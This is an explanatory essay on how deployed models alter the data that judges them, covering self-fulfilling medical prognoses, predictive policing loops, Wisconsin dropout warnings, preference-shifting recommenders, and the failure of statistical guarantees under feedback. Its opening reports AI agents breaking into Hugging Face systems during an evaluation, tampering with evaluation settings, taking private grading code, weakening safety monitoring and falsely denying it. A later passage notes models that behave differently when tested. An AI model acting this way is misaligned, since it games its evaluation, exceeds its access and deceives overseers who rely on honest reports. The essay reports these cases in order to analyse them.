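In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, some of its agents also changed evaluation settings that month and retrieved private grading code.

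These incidents show that agents can act on the process that evaluates them even when nobody has designed an experiment to allow it. The agents directed so much effort at the scoring that it was probably not an accident. They may have been pursuing reward, or they may have had a habit of looking for grading code because doing so was rewarded in training. METR judged their motive from what they did and wrote, but telling these two explanations apart would require changing what the agents believed about the scoring.

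Other cases are more ambiguous. ABC News reported that in October OpenAI described two incidents in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be benign over-persistence, a side effect of trying too hard to finish a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

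## Whether a stable outcome is a good one

A deployed system can do lasting harm without pursuing reward. If people act on its predictions, they may make those predictions come true, and the system will then look accurate. Retraining won't correct this, because a stable model is already the best fit to the data it produces.

### A prognosis that comes true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It trains a model on past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy, and the model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive for six months. The centre therefore stops treating them. But radiotherapy works better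 on fast-growing tumours, so these are the patients it was helping.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour and treats anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. The survival rates below are invented.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| The centre follows the model | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

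The AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks people. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

A check of calibration, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would detect the change. The model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in this setting a model stays calibrated after deployment only if deploying it made no difference to anyone's outcome. So a loss of calibration shows that deploying the model changed outcomes, but not whether it improved them.

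They study a single deployment. If the centre retrains the model, even this warning disappears. The new model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, the centre still withholds treatment, and 20% of those patients survive. The model is now calibrated and stable. It is also optimal in the sense used earlier, because its average squared error is 0.20 and any model that led the centre to treat everyone would have an error of at least 0.24. Stability and optimality describe how well a model predicts survival, not how many patients survive.

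Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive conditions under which a harmful model passes a check of its AUC. They assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups and changes the treatment of one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment goes to the patients with the best forecasts and never lowers anyone's chance of survival, the AUC can't fall. Deployment is harmful if it takes treatment from a group that the treatment helps, or gives it to a group that it hurts. Both conditions hold whenever a hospital that treated everyone withdraws a helpful treatment from patients with poor forecasts, however accurate the model was before deployment.

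The same change in AUC can therefore mean opposite things.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best forecasts | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best forecasts | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

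For example, suppose doctors start giving a drug to people a model rates at high risk of a heart attack, and it halves that group's risk from 30% to 15%. If an equally large low-risk group stays at 10%, the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients whose outlook is poor. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful deployments raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found that American and European drug regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI concentrated on predictive performance.

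### Patrols that find crime where they look

A feedback loop can also distort the records while the outcomes stay the same. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends police to areas where they have found crime before. In the model, an urn holds red balls for region A and black balls for region B. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching region and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

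If both regions have the same crime rate, each region's share of patrols still settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If 10% of patrols in A and 11% in B find a crime, B's share of patrols tends to 100%.

That theorem describes the very long run. In percentage terms, B's pile grows 1.1 times as fast as A's, so if the piles start equal, A's has to grow about a thousandfold before B gets two thirds of the patrols. Discarding old records speeds this up. A simulation based on Oakland, California, discarded 1% of the records each day. Within 1,000 days, patrols converged on the region with more drug crime, although it had only 56.7% of the two regions' total.

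Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where police patrol. If reported crimes and those police discover count equally and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives region A 46.4% of the patrols, close to its 47.6% share of the crime. But actual reporting rates differ between areas, and in the researchers' simulation of PredPol, a commercial system, runaway feedback remained possible even with many reports.

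Their correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police go to each region. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover there, and 10% of those they discover in B. The expected additions are then

A: 0.9 × λ_A × 0.1,

B: 0.1 × λ_B × 0.9,

where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The patrol shares cancel out, so the records grow in proportion to the true rates. In simulations, the corrected systems moved towards the right split. The police have to keep visiting both regions, however, since there is nothing to correct where nobody patrols. For the same reason the method couldn't repair the radiotherapy model, because after deployment no patient with a fast-growing tumour gets the treatment.

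### Warnings that make themselves false

A warning that helps people prevent an outcome should often turn out to be wrong. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department predicted each middle school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled pupils high-risk if this chance, plus a margin of about three percentage points, was below 78.5%, and advised schools to help those pupils first.

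*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023, published in 2025) compared pupils just below the cutoff with otherwise very similar pupils just above it. Among 1,888 pupils, being labelled high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large benefit, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6, so the labels may have had no effect. Farina and Perdomo cite this study to support their claim that graduation jumps at the cutoff, but that claim is stronger than the study's own conclusion.

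The estimate combines any help that pupils received with any harm from the label itself. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a former pupil who objected that calling children high-risk denies them a chance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state didn't systematically record how schools responded to the scores. Without those records, nobody can separate the two effects.

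The predictions were also too pessimistic, and the errors were too large for successful warnings to explain. White pupils with a predicted graduation chance of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Even the top of the confidence interval for the label's effect would explain only a quarter of that gap, unless the label helped these pupils much more than those near the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have done as well by directing help to schools with low graduation rates, without scoring individual pupils.

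Retraining can remove a warning that works, as in the earlier example of a school whose predictions alternate forever. If help raises a pupil's chance of graduating from 75% to 80%, a model retrained on pupils who got help predicts 80%, so similar pupils lose the high-risk label and the help that came with it. A developer who judged the system by its accuracy would count its success as an error. A model can avoid this by predicting the pupil's chance of graduating without help, which stays at 75%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this kind for medicine. Such models require a record of who received help, which Wisconsin did not have.

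### Judging a system by wishes that it has changed

Survival and graduation are at least clear goals. When a system changes what people want, the goal depends on when they are asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, and each showing is worth −100 to him. One showing makes him a believer, and each showing after that is worth +100. If the recommender stops showing them, he returns to his original views.

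Suppose the recommender runs for ten days and showing nothing is worth 0 to either version of Bob. The table compares showing him conspiracy theories every day with never showing them.

| Whose wishes count | Value of showing them every day | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | Never |
| Bob's on each day | +800 | Every day |
| Bob's at the end | +1,000 | Every day |
| Bob's as they would have been without the system | −1,000 | Never |
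| Both versions of Bob, each with a veto | −1,000 for one, +1,000 for the other | Never |

Recommenders trained on long-term engagement come closest to the day-by-day standard, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Chatbots trained on ratings of finished answers come closer to the final standard. Both standards reward changing Bob. Once he is a believer, he clicks on what he sees and says he is satisfied, so the developer sees no reason in his data or in a survey to change the model.

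Most people would probably side with the original Bob, but judging outcomes by a user's initial wishes fails in other cases. If Bob is already a believer when he signs up, this standard implies that the system should keep him one, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. By the same standard, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

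One standard judges an outcome by the wishes people would have had without the system. This avoids holding people to their initial views, but it doesn't count any improvement a tutor or therapy chatbot makes on what would have happened anyway. The veto standard allows a change only if every version of the person finds the result at least as good as having no system, and in many cases only doing nothing meets that standard. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical.

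We can't tell from the numbers which standard is right. Suppose the same numbers describe someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it after one session. Many people would now side with the later self, although the mathematics is the same. Somebody has to decide which changes in a person are legitimate, and a developer who trains on clicks or ratings has made that decision without stating it.

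### Beliefs that go round in a loop

Beliefs can form the same kind of feedback loop. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group of people who each gather evidence about an unknown quantity and also consult the same language model. The language model learns from what the users tell it, so its answers partly repeat what they said. The users treat those answers as independent evidence, and so they all count the same evidence repeatedly.

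Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the model gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's. Each pass from users to model and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Everyone eventually learns the truth if this product is at most 1, but the group is certain to settle on a false value if it is higher. At 1.1, an observation that has gone round 100 times counts almost 14,000 times as much as a new one, so later evidence can't correct early errors. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1, though people may trust a source less when it represents more people.

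The evidence that this happens is weak so far. In a simulation, 100 agents played by a small language model consulted an authority that only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics tested, they converged on an extreme view. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and language models may be easier to persuade than people.

Qiu and colleagues also analysed 837,989 conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards after each of three changes of model version. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures indicated a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

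Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and any of these could change what people write about. Less variety also doesn't mean that beliefs became false. A better test would randomly assign users to one of two models that differ only in whether their training data include text from people who used earlier versions.

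### What stability makes measurable

Supporters of stability don't claim that it makes an outcome good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such models produce never contradict them. A better defence of stability is that it is a minimum condition for measuring what a system does. If every retraining changes both the model and the data, a trial of this month's model may be a poor guide to next month's. Once the loop has settled, a trial's result can remain valid as long as the surrounding conditions stay the same.

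But a settled system produces little evidence about its own effects. Hardt's method of calculating the feedback strength, for example, compares two successive rounds of retraining. When the predictions stop changing, both rounds give the same data and the method no longer works. Somebody then has to vary the system on purpose to measure the feedback.

For medicine, Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give randomly chosen doctors or clinics access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other patients. In the radiotherapy example, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. A trial that randomised individual patients would detect this drop four times out of five with just under 400 patients in each group, and one that randomised whole clinics would need more. Researchers also have to break down the results by type of patient. If only 5% of patients had fast-growing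 tumours, the same harm to them would lower overall survival by one percentage point.

A successful trial in one place may not carry over to another. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a job centre in Bavaria that uses a model to predict people's risk of long-term unemployment and offers training to those at high risk. They ask whether the model would work for all of Germany. In the worst case they analyse, people in the sample make the predictions come true while people elsewhere make them false, so the model looks more accurate on the people its developers can check than it is on everyone else.

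When a system changes what people want or believe, a trial can supply several of the standards that Carroll and colleagues compare. Researchers can record what people want before and after the trial, and a control group shows how their wishes would have changed without the system. If these standards give different verdicts, as they do for Bob, a larger trial won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to say which standard its safety claim relies on.

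## What happens to each kind of statistical and testing guarantee

Developers rarely run a trial for every change, so between trials they rely on general guarantees. Some of these still hold under conditions already described: retraining converges if the model's influence is weak, mixtures of policies can be locally stable, and some training designs remove the incentive to tamper. Guarantees from statistics, testing and proof each rely on independence at a different step, so each needs a different fix.

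### Coverage

*Conformal prediction* puts a range around each of a model's predictions and guarantees how often the ranges will contain the true value. Suppose a bank wants ranges for its customers' future debts that are right 90% of the time. It takes 99 past customers who were not in the training data and calculates the model's error for each. The range for each new customer extends above and below the prediction by the 90th smallest of these errors. If the new customer is exchangeable with the old ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the range with 90% probability. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though the ranges will be wider.

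The argument about places in the ranking fails if deploying the model changes the customers. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, measure this change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Being inside the range is one such event, so coverage can't fall by more than this distance. Their sensitivity L limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model. If retraining has brought the model within a distance d of the stable one, and the bank calibrates on fresh data from the deployed model, then at the stable model

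coverage ≥ 90% − L·d.

With L = 0.5 and d = 0.04, for example, coverage is at least 88%.

Getting close to the stable model takes the most data. Suppose the model is a single predicted probability θ, and the true probability is a + 0.9θ, so that L is 0.9. If a is 0.05, the stable prediction is 50%, and if a is 0.06, it is 60%. For any deployed θ, the true probabilities in these two cases differ by only one percentage point, although the stable predictions differ by ten. Detecting a difference a tenth as large takes about 100 times as much data. In general, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9.

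Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no procedure with useful ranges can do much better in the worst case, and that retraining comes close to this limit if the loss is smooth and has enough curvature. Without those conditions, their method can need 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data, or 1,000 times at L = 0.9. In their simulations, bringing coverage within two percentage points of the target took about 200 samples without feedback and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The increase was about sixfold rather than elevenfold because part of the data requirement did not depend on the feedback.

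When L is 1 or more, collecting more data can't secure the guarantee. Suppose the true probability is always slightly above the prediction in one environment and always slightly below it in another. Retraining drives the first towards nearly all 1s and the second towards nearly all 0s. For any amount of data, two such environments can be too similar for anyone to tell them apart reliably in time. The answer "1" is right in one and wrong in the other, and the only answer that is safe in both is "0 or 1", which is useless. No procedure can therefore promise useful coverage in every environment with L of 1 or more. A particular system with a high L may still be easy to predict, but its developer would have to know more about it than L to promise useful coverage.

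In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, a bank lends to everyone whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a cutoff. Receiving a loan changes a person's chance of default by λ. Moving the cutoff affects only the people between its old and new positions, so L = λB, where B is the highest density of scores. If a loan raises the chance of default by 20 percentage points, and no hundredth of the scale contains more than 2.5% of applicants, then L = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The bank could lower L by making smaller loans, which would probably reduce λ.

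However, this L depends on the units. If the same bank measured scores from 0 to 1,000, L would be 0.0005. The limit of 1 is meaningful only when the distance between models is tied to the data, as it is when the model's parameter is a predicted probability. Before relying on λB, the bank would have to check how far retraining moves its cutoff.

A bank needs the additional data to guarantee coverage at the point where retraining will settle, but it can avoid this requirement if it stops retraining. If it deploys a fixed model and calibrates on the data collected afterward, the ordinary 90% guarantee holds for later customers however large L is, as long as customers react to the model and not to the ranges. With or without retraining, the guarantee is an average over all customers, so coverage may be much lower for some groups.

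Well-calibrated probabilities are easier to guarantee than useful prediction sets. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite a 2025 proof by Perdomo that forecasts can match observed frequencies across many groups at once, however strongly people react to the forecasts. But if an event happens half the time, a forecast of 50% is calibrated, while a prediction set with 90% coverage would have to include both outcomes, so it would rule out neither.

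### Limits on risk

Other guarantees limit how often something bad happens. Suppose the bank approves applications automatically if its model classifies them as safe, and sends the rest to a person. It wants to be 90% sure that at most 10% of all applications will be approved automatically and then end in serious arrears. If applicants' behavior never changed, the bank could test every approval threshold on past data and choose the least cautious one that passes. But people may apply differently under a new threshold, and data from the old one don't show how.

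Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, solve this by moving in steps. The bank starts with a threshold λ so cautious that it approves nothing automatically. After each deployment it collects new data, and it lowers λ only as far as

observed loss at λ + margin for sampling error + τ·(current λ − λ) ≤ limit.

The last term allows for people's reaction, and it is large enough if τ is at least the sensitivity of the losses to the threshold. In that case, with the chosen probability, every threshold along the way keeps the risk within the limit, and the final threshold is not much more cautious than necessary. The proof also requires the loss to change continuously with λ and never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious.

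If the limit is 10% and the sampling margin is 2%, the bank can lower λ by at most 0.08/τ in one round, even if it has seen no losses. That is 0.16 if τ is 0.5 and 0.04 if τ is 2, so a larger τ means more rounds. If the margins are too wide for the amount of data, the procedure returns the starting threshold, and the bank automates nothing.

Li and colleagues tested the method on credit data with simulated applicants who made themselves look safer when this would get them approved. The sensitivity was at most 1.38. The method kept the risk within its limit whenever τ was at least 1.38, and also for some smaller values, including 0.5. Limiting the average of the worst 10% of losses required a τ ten times the sensitivity, and the researchers used 10,000 applicants per round instead of 2,000.

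The weak point is that the bank must choose τ before it knows how strongly people react. If it sets τ too low, it may learn this only from the losses in the next round.

An agent that chooses among many actions has no single threshold to adjust. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far a new policy can depart from one whose risk is already acceptable. Suppose an old medical chatbot gives bold answers 10% of the time and a new one gives them 80% of the time. If a fifth of bold answers are harmful and cautious answers never are, the old chatbot gives harmful answers 2% of the time and the new one 16%. The developer can estimate the new chatbot's rate from the old one's logs by counting each bold answer eight times, because the new chatbot is eight times as likely to give one.

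The method then gives each answer a probability proportional to

min(new policy's probability, k × old policy's probability).

As k increases, the policy shifts from the old one to the new one. The developer raises k until the estimated harm, plus an allowance for limited data, reaches the limit. With a 5% limit and plenty of data, k would be 2/3, and the chatbot would give bold answers 25% of the time. The guarantee covers average harm and holds to within a small error if no single record strongly affects the choice of k.

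In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecular design problem. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals were soon breaking the constraints. Moderate limits, above 60%, kept violations under control and slightly improved the best result, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The method corrects for changes in the agent's actions, but it assumes that the mix of questions and the effect of a given answer stay the same. If users hear that the chatbot has become bolder, they may bring it harder cases. If 40% of bold answers to those cases are harmful, the real rate of harm is 10%, while the estimate from the old logs is still 5%. Prinster and colleagues say that developers may have to recalibrate when the mix of questions changes, and they point to monitoring methods that can detect the change.

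### Generalisation

Bounds on the difference between a model's error on its sample and its error on new cases usually assume that both come from the same distribution. Rodemann and colleagues, who studied the example of the Bavarian job centre, replace this assumption with a limit on how far people's reactions can have moved the data. Their bound has the form

difference in error ≤ sampling term + reaction term.

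The sampling term shrinks as the sample grows. The reaction term depends on m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the model, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it if the same share reacts.

The researchers illustrated the bound with the records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. The data for 1,816 of these people (3%) changed within 14 days, and the researchers treated these changes as reactions to a model. With 95% probability, the difference in error was then at most 0.30, and the reaction term contributed 0.29 of that bound. On the same scale, a model that always predicts 50% has an error of 0.69, so the bound is loose even though few people reacted.

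Repeated retraining can loosen the guarantee. Let q combine how strongly the data react to the model with how far retraining then moves the model. After T rounds of reactions, the guarantee's reaction term is proportional to (q^T − 1)/(q − 1). This factor never exceeds 2 if q is 0.5, but it reaches about 113 after ten rounds if q is 1.5.

The bound implies a trade-off between changing people's outcomes and learning from them. When the researchers simulated a job centre that gave training to between 1% and 50% of its clients, the bound grew with the share who received it, so helping more people weakens the guarantees that the centre's records can support about everyone else.

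Rodemann and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, if they want the strongest guarantee for a new population. Developers would then use later rounds only to estimate how many people will react. This advice is about what a developer can prove. A retrained model may still be more accurate in practice, especially if the new population reacts as the sample did.

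### Regret

Ordinary regret compares a learner with the best single action but doesn't account for how the environment would have responded to that action. If the environment's responses depend on past actions, a learner can have low regret and still perform very badly.

Suppose an assistant can either interrupt its user or wait. If it interrupts, the user is irritated and the assistant loses one point in the next round, whatever it does then. If it waits, it loses nothing in the next round. Over 100 rounds, an assistant that always interrupts loses 99 points, while one that always waits loses nothing. Yet the first assistant's ordinary regret is zero, because ordinary regret takes the user's irritation in each round as given, and waiting in that round would not have reduced that round's loss.

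Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can achieve low regret in this way by making the alternatives look bad. If x₁, …, x_t are the actions taken so far and f_t is the loss in round t, ordinary regret is

Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y).

They propose *policy regret*, which lets the environment respond to the alternative from the beginning:

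Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

The interrupting assistant's policy regret is 99.

No learner can keep policy regret low in every environment. Any learner choosing between two actions has at least a one-half probability of picking one of them first. If the environment deducts one point in every later round when the learner started with that action, and nothing otherwise, the learner loses at least half a point per round on average. It has to make its first choice before it has learned anything, and it can't repair the mistake afterwards. Its ordinary regret is still zero. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the argument to agents that act over many steps.

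A guarantee is possible if the environment's response depends only on the last m actions. To get it, the learner repeats each action for a block of more than m rounds and learns only from the block's average loss. The assistant would find that ten waits in a row give a total loss of at most one point, while ten interruptions in a row give at least nine.

Using blocks slows learning. Total regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. Ignoring constants, bringing the average regret down to 0.01 per round takes a million rounds instead of 10,000. If a recommender's users take three months to change their habits, each block has to last longer than that. The guarantee also compares the learner only with repeating one action forever, not with a more flexible policy.

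### Tests and proofs made before release

A pre-release test covers only cases that existed before anyone reacted to the system. The system may also behave differently after release. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by OECD.AI, cites the same safety report's finding that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance.

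A mathematical proof of safety can cover every case its assumptions allow, which no finite test can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three parts of such a proof: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Self-induced shift affects the world model. If deployment changes how people behave, the proof is still valid for the modelled world but may no longer apply to the real one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) adds that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on, partly because errors in feedback can persist through later updates.

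*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore recommends that people be able to check the world model while the system runs. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) has a method for doing this in robotics. It uses a tool called ModelPlex to derive a monitor from the verified model. The monitor regularly checks whether the sensor readings and the robot's next action are consistent with the model. If they aren't, the robot takes a safe action, such as stopping.

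Suppose a robot's safety proof applies only if nobody moves faster than two metres per second. When people learn that the robot always gives way, some start running past it. The monitor detects the higher speed and stops the robot. The remaining guarantee is conditional. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the system is safe if the monitor's condition holds for the current measurements and control choices.

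This works only if the sensors measure what has changed and a safe fallback exists. A robot can stop, but some effects on people outlast the system that caused them. On X, for instance, people who switched off the algorithmic feed kept following the same kinds of accounts.

### Staged release, holdouts and repeated tests

Developers can partly restore these guarantees by collecting evidence after release. In a staged release, they deploy the system to a growing share of users and check the results at each stage. Performative risk control formalizes this idea, but it makes decisions less conservative at each stage instead of adding users.

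Comparing two versions on separate groups of users can mislead if both versions learn from the same data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes an experiment in which a platform recommended more recent posts to users in some countries. The platform did not change the algorithm in the other countries, but that algorithm learned from the first group's data, so users there also began to consume more recent posts.

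Such a comparison can even favour the worse version. A recommender that only shows what has worked best can get stuck on a mediocre choice when it runs alone. In a shared test, it learns from the other version's experiments without getting the poor results that some of them produce, so it looks better. Once the company gives it to everyone, those experiments stop. The paper proves, for several standard algorithms, that this reversal happens when the worse version experiments too little, but not when it experiments too much.

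Giving each version its own data would prevent the problem, but each would then learn more slowly and the company would have to maintain two training systems. Checking for the problem with a staged release takes less work. The company moves more users to the apparent winner and watches the average result across all users. If the average falls, the apparent winner is probably the wrong version. Like the experiments on feeds, a staged release can still miss reactions that begin only at full scale.

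A holdout is a random group whose treatment the model doesn't influence. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. Refitting the score to these women's outcomes would make it underestimate the danger, just as retraining can remove a school's warning that works. If doctors instead treat a random group without using the score, that group's outcomes show the risk that the score is meant to predict. This works even without records of who received aspirin because of the score, which Wisconsin's schools lacked for their own warnings. The group has to be random, so women who received a score but no aspirin are not a substitute, because most of them had low scores.

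The holdout harms the women in it, because their doctors prescribe aspirin less accurately. A small holdout harms fewer people but makes the next score less accurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen holdout size, the total harm grows like N^(2/3) for a population of N. A population 1,000 times as large would have about 100 times the total harm, or a tenth as much per person. They argue that holding no one out can be less ethical, because errors in a badly updated score affect the whole population.

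Repeated testing keeps a guarantee up to date, but each result covers only the system and the people as they were during that test. If the developer wants a single guarantee to cover all the tests, running more of them also makes each one less precise. Suppose a developer accepts a 10% chance of error and uses 2,000 cases in each test. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single test has a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. If 20 tests split the 10% equally, each is allowed only a 0.5% chance of error, and its margin rises to 3.9 points.

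| Guarantee | Assumption that fails | What survives | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | New cases are exchangeable with old ones | Coverage at the stable model, if L is below 1 | About 1/(1 − L)² times the data |
| Risk limit for a threshold | The threshold doesn't change the data | A limit that holds at every step | Small steps; a bound on people's reaction |
| Risk limit for a policy | Contexts and the effects of actions stay the same | An average limit while they do | A policy held close to the old one; recalibration |
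| Generalisation | The sample and new cases share one distribution | A bound that grows with the share of people who react | Weaker promises the more the model changes people |
| Low regret | Losses don't depend on past actions | Low policy regret, if the environment's memory is short | Long blocks and slower learning |
| Test before release | Deployment produces the same cases and behaviour | A result for the tested conditions, renewed by later tests | Holdouts, staged release and wider margins |
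| Proof from a world model | The world keeps to the model | Safety while a monitor's condition holds | Sensors, a safe fallback and interruptions |
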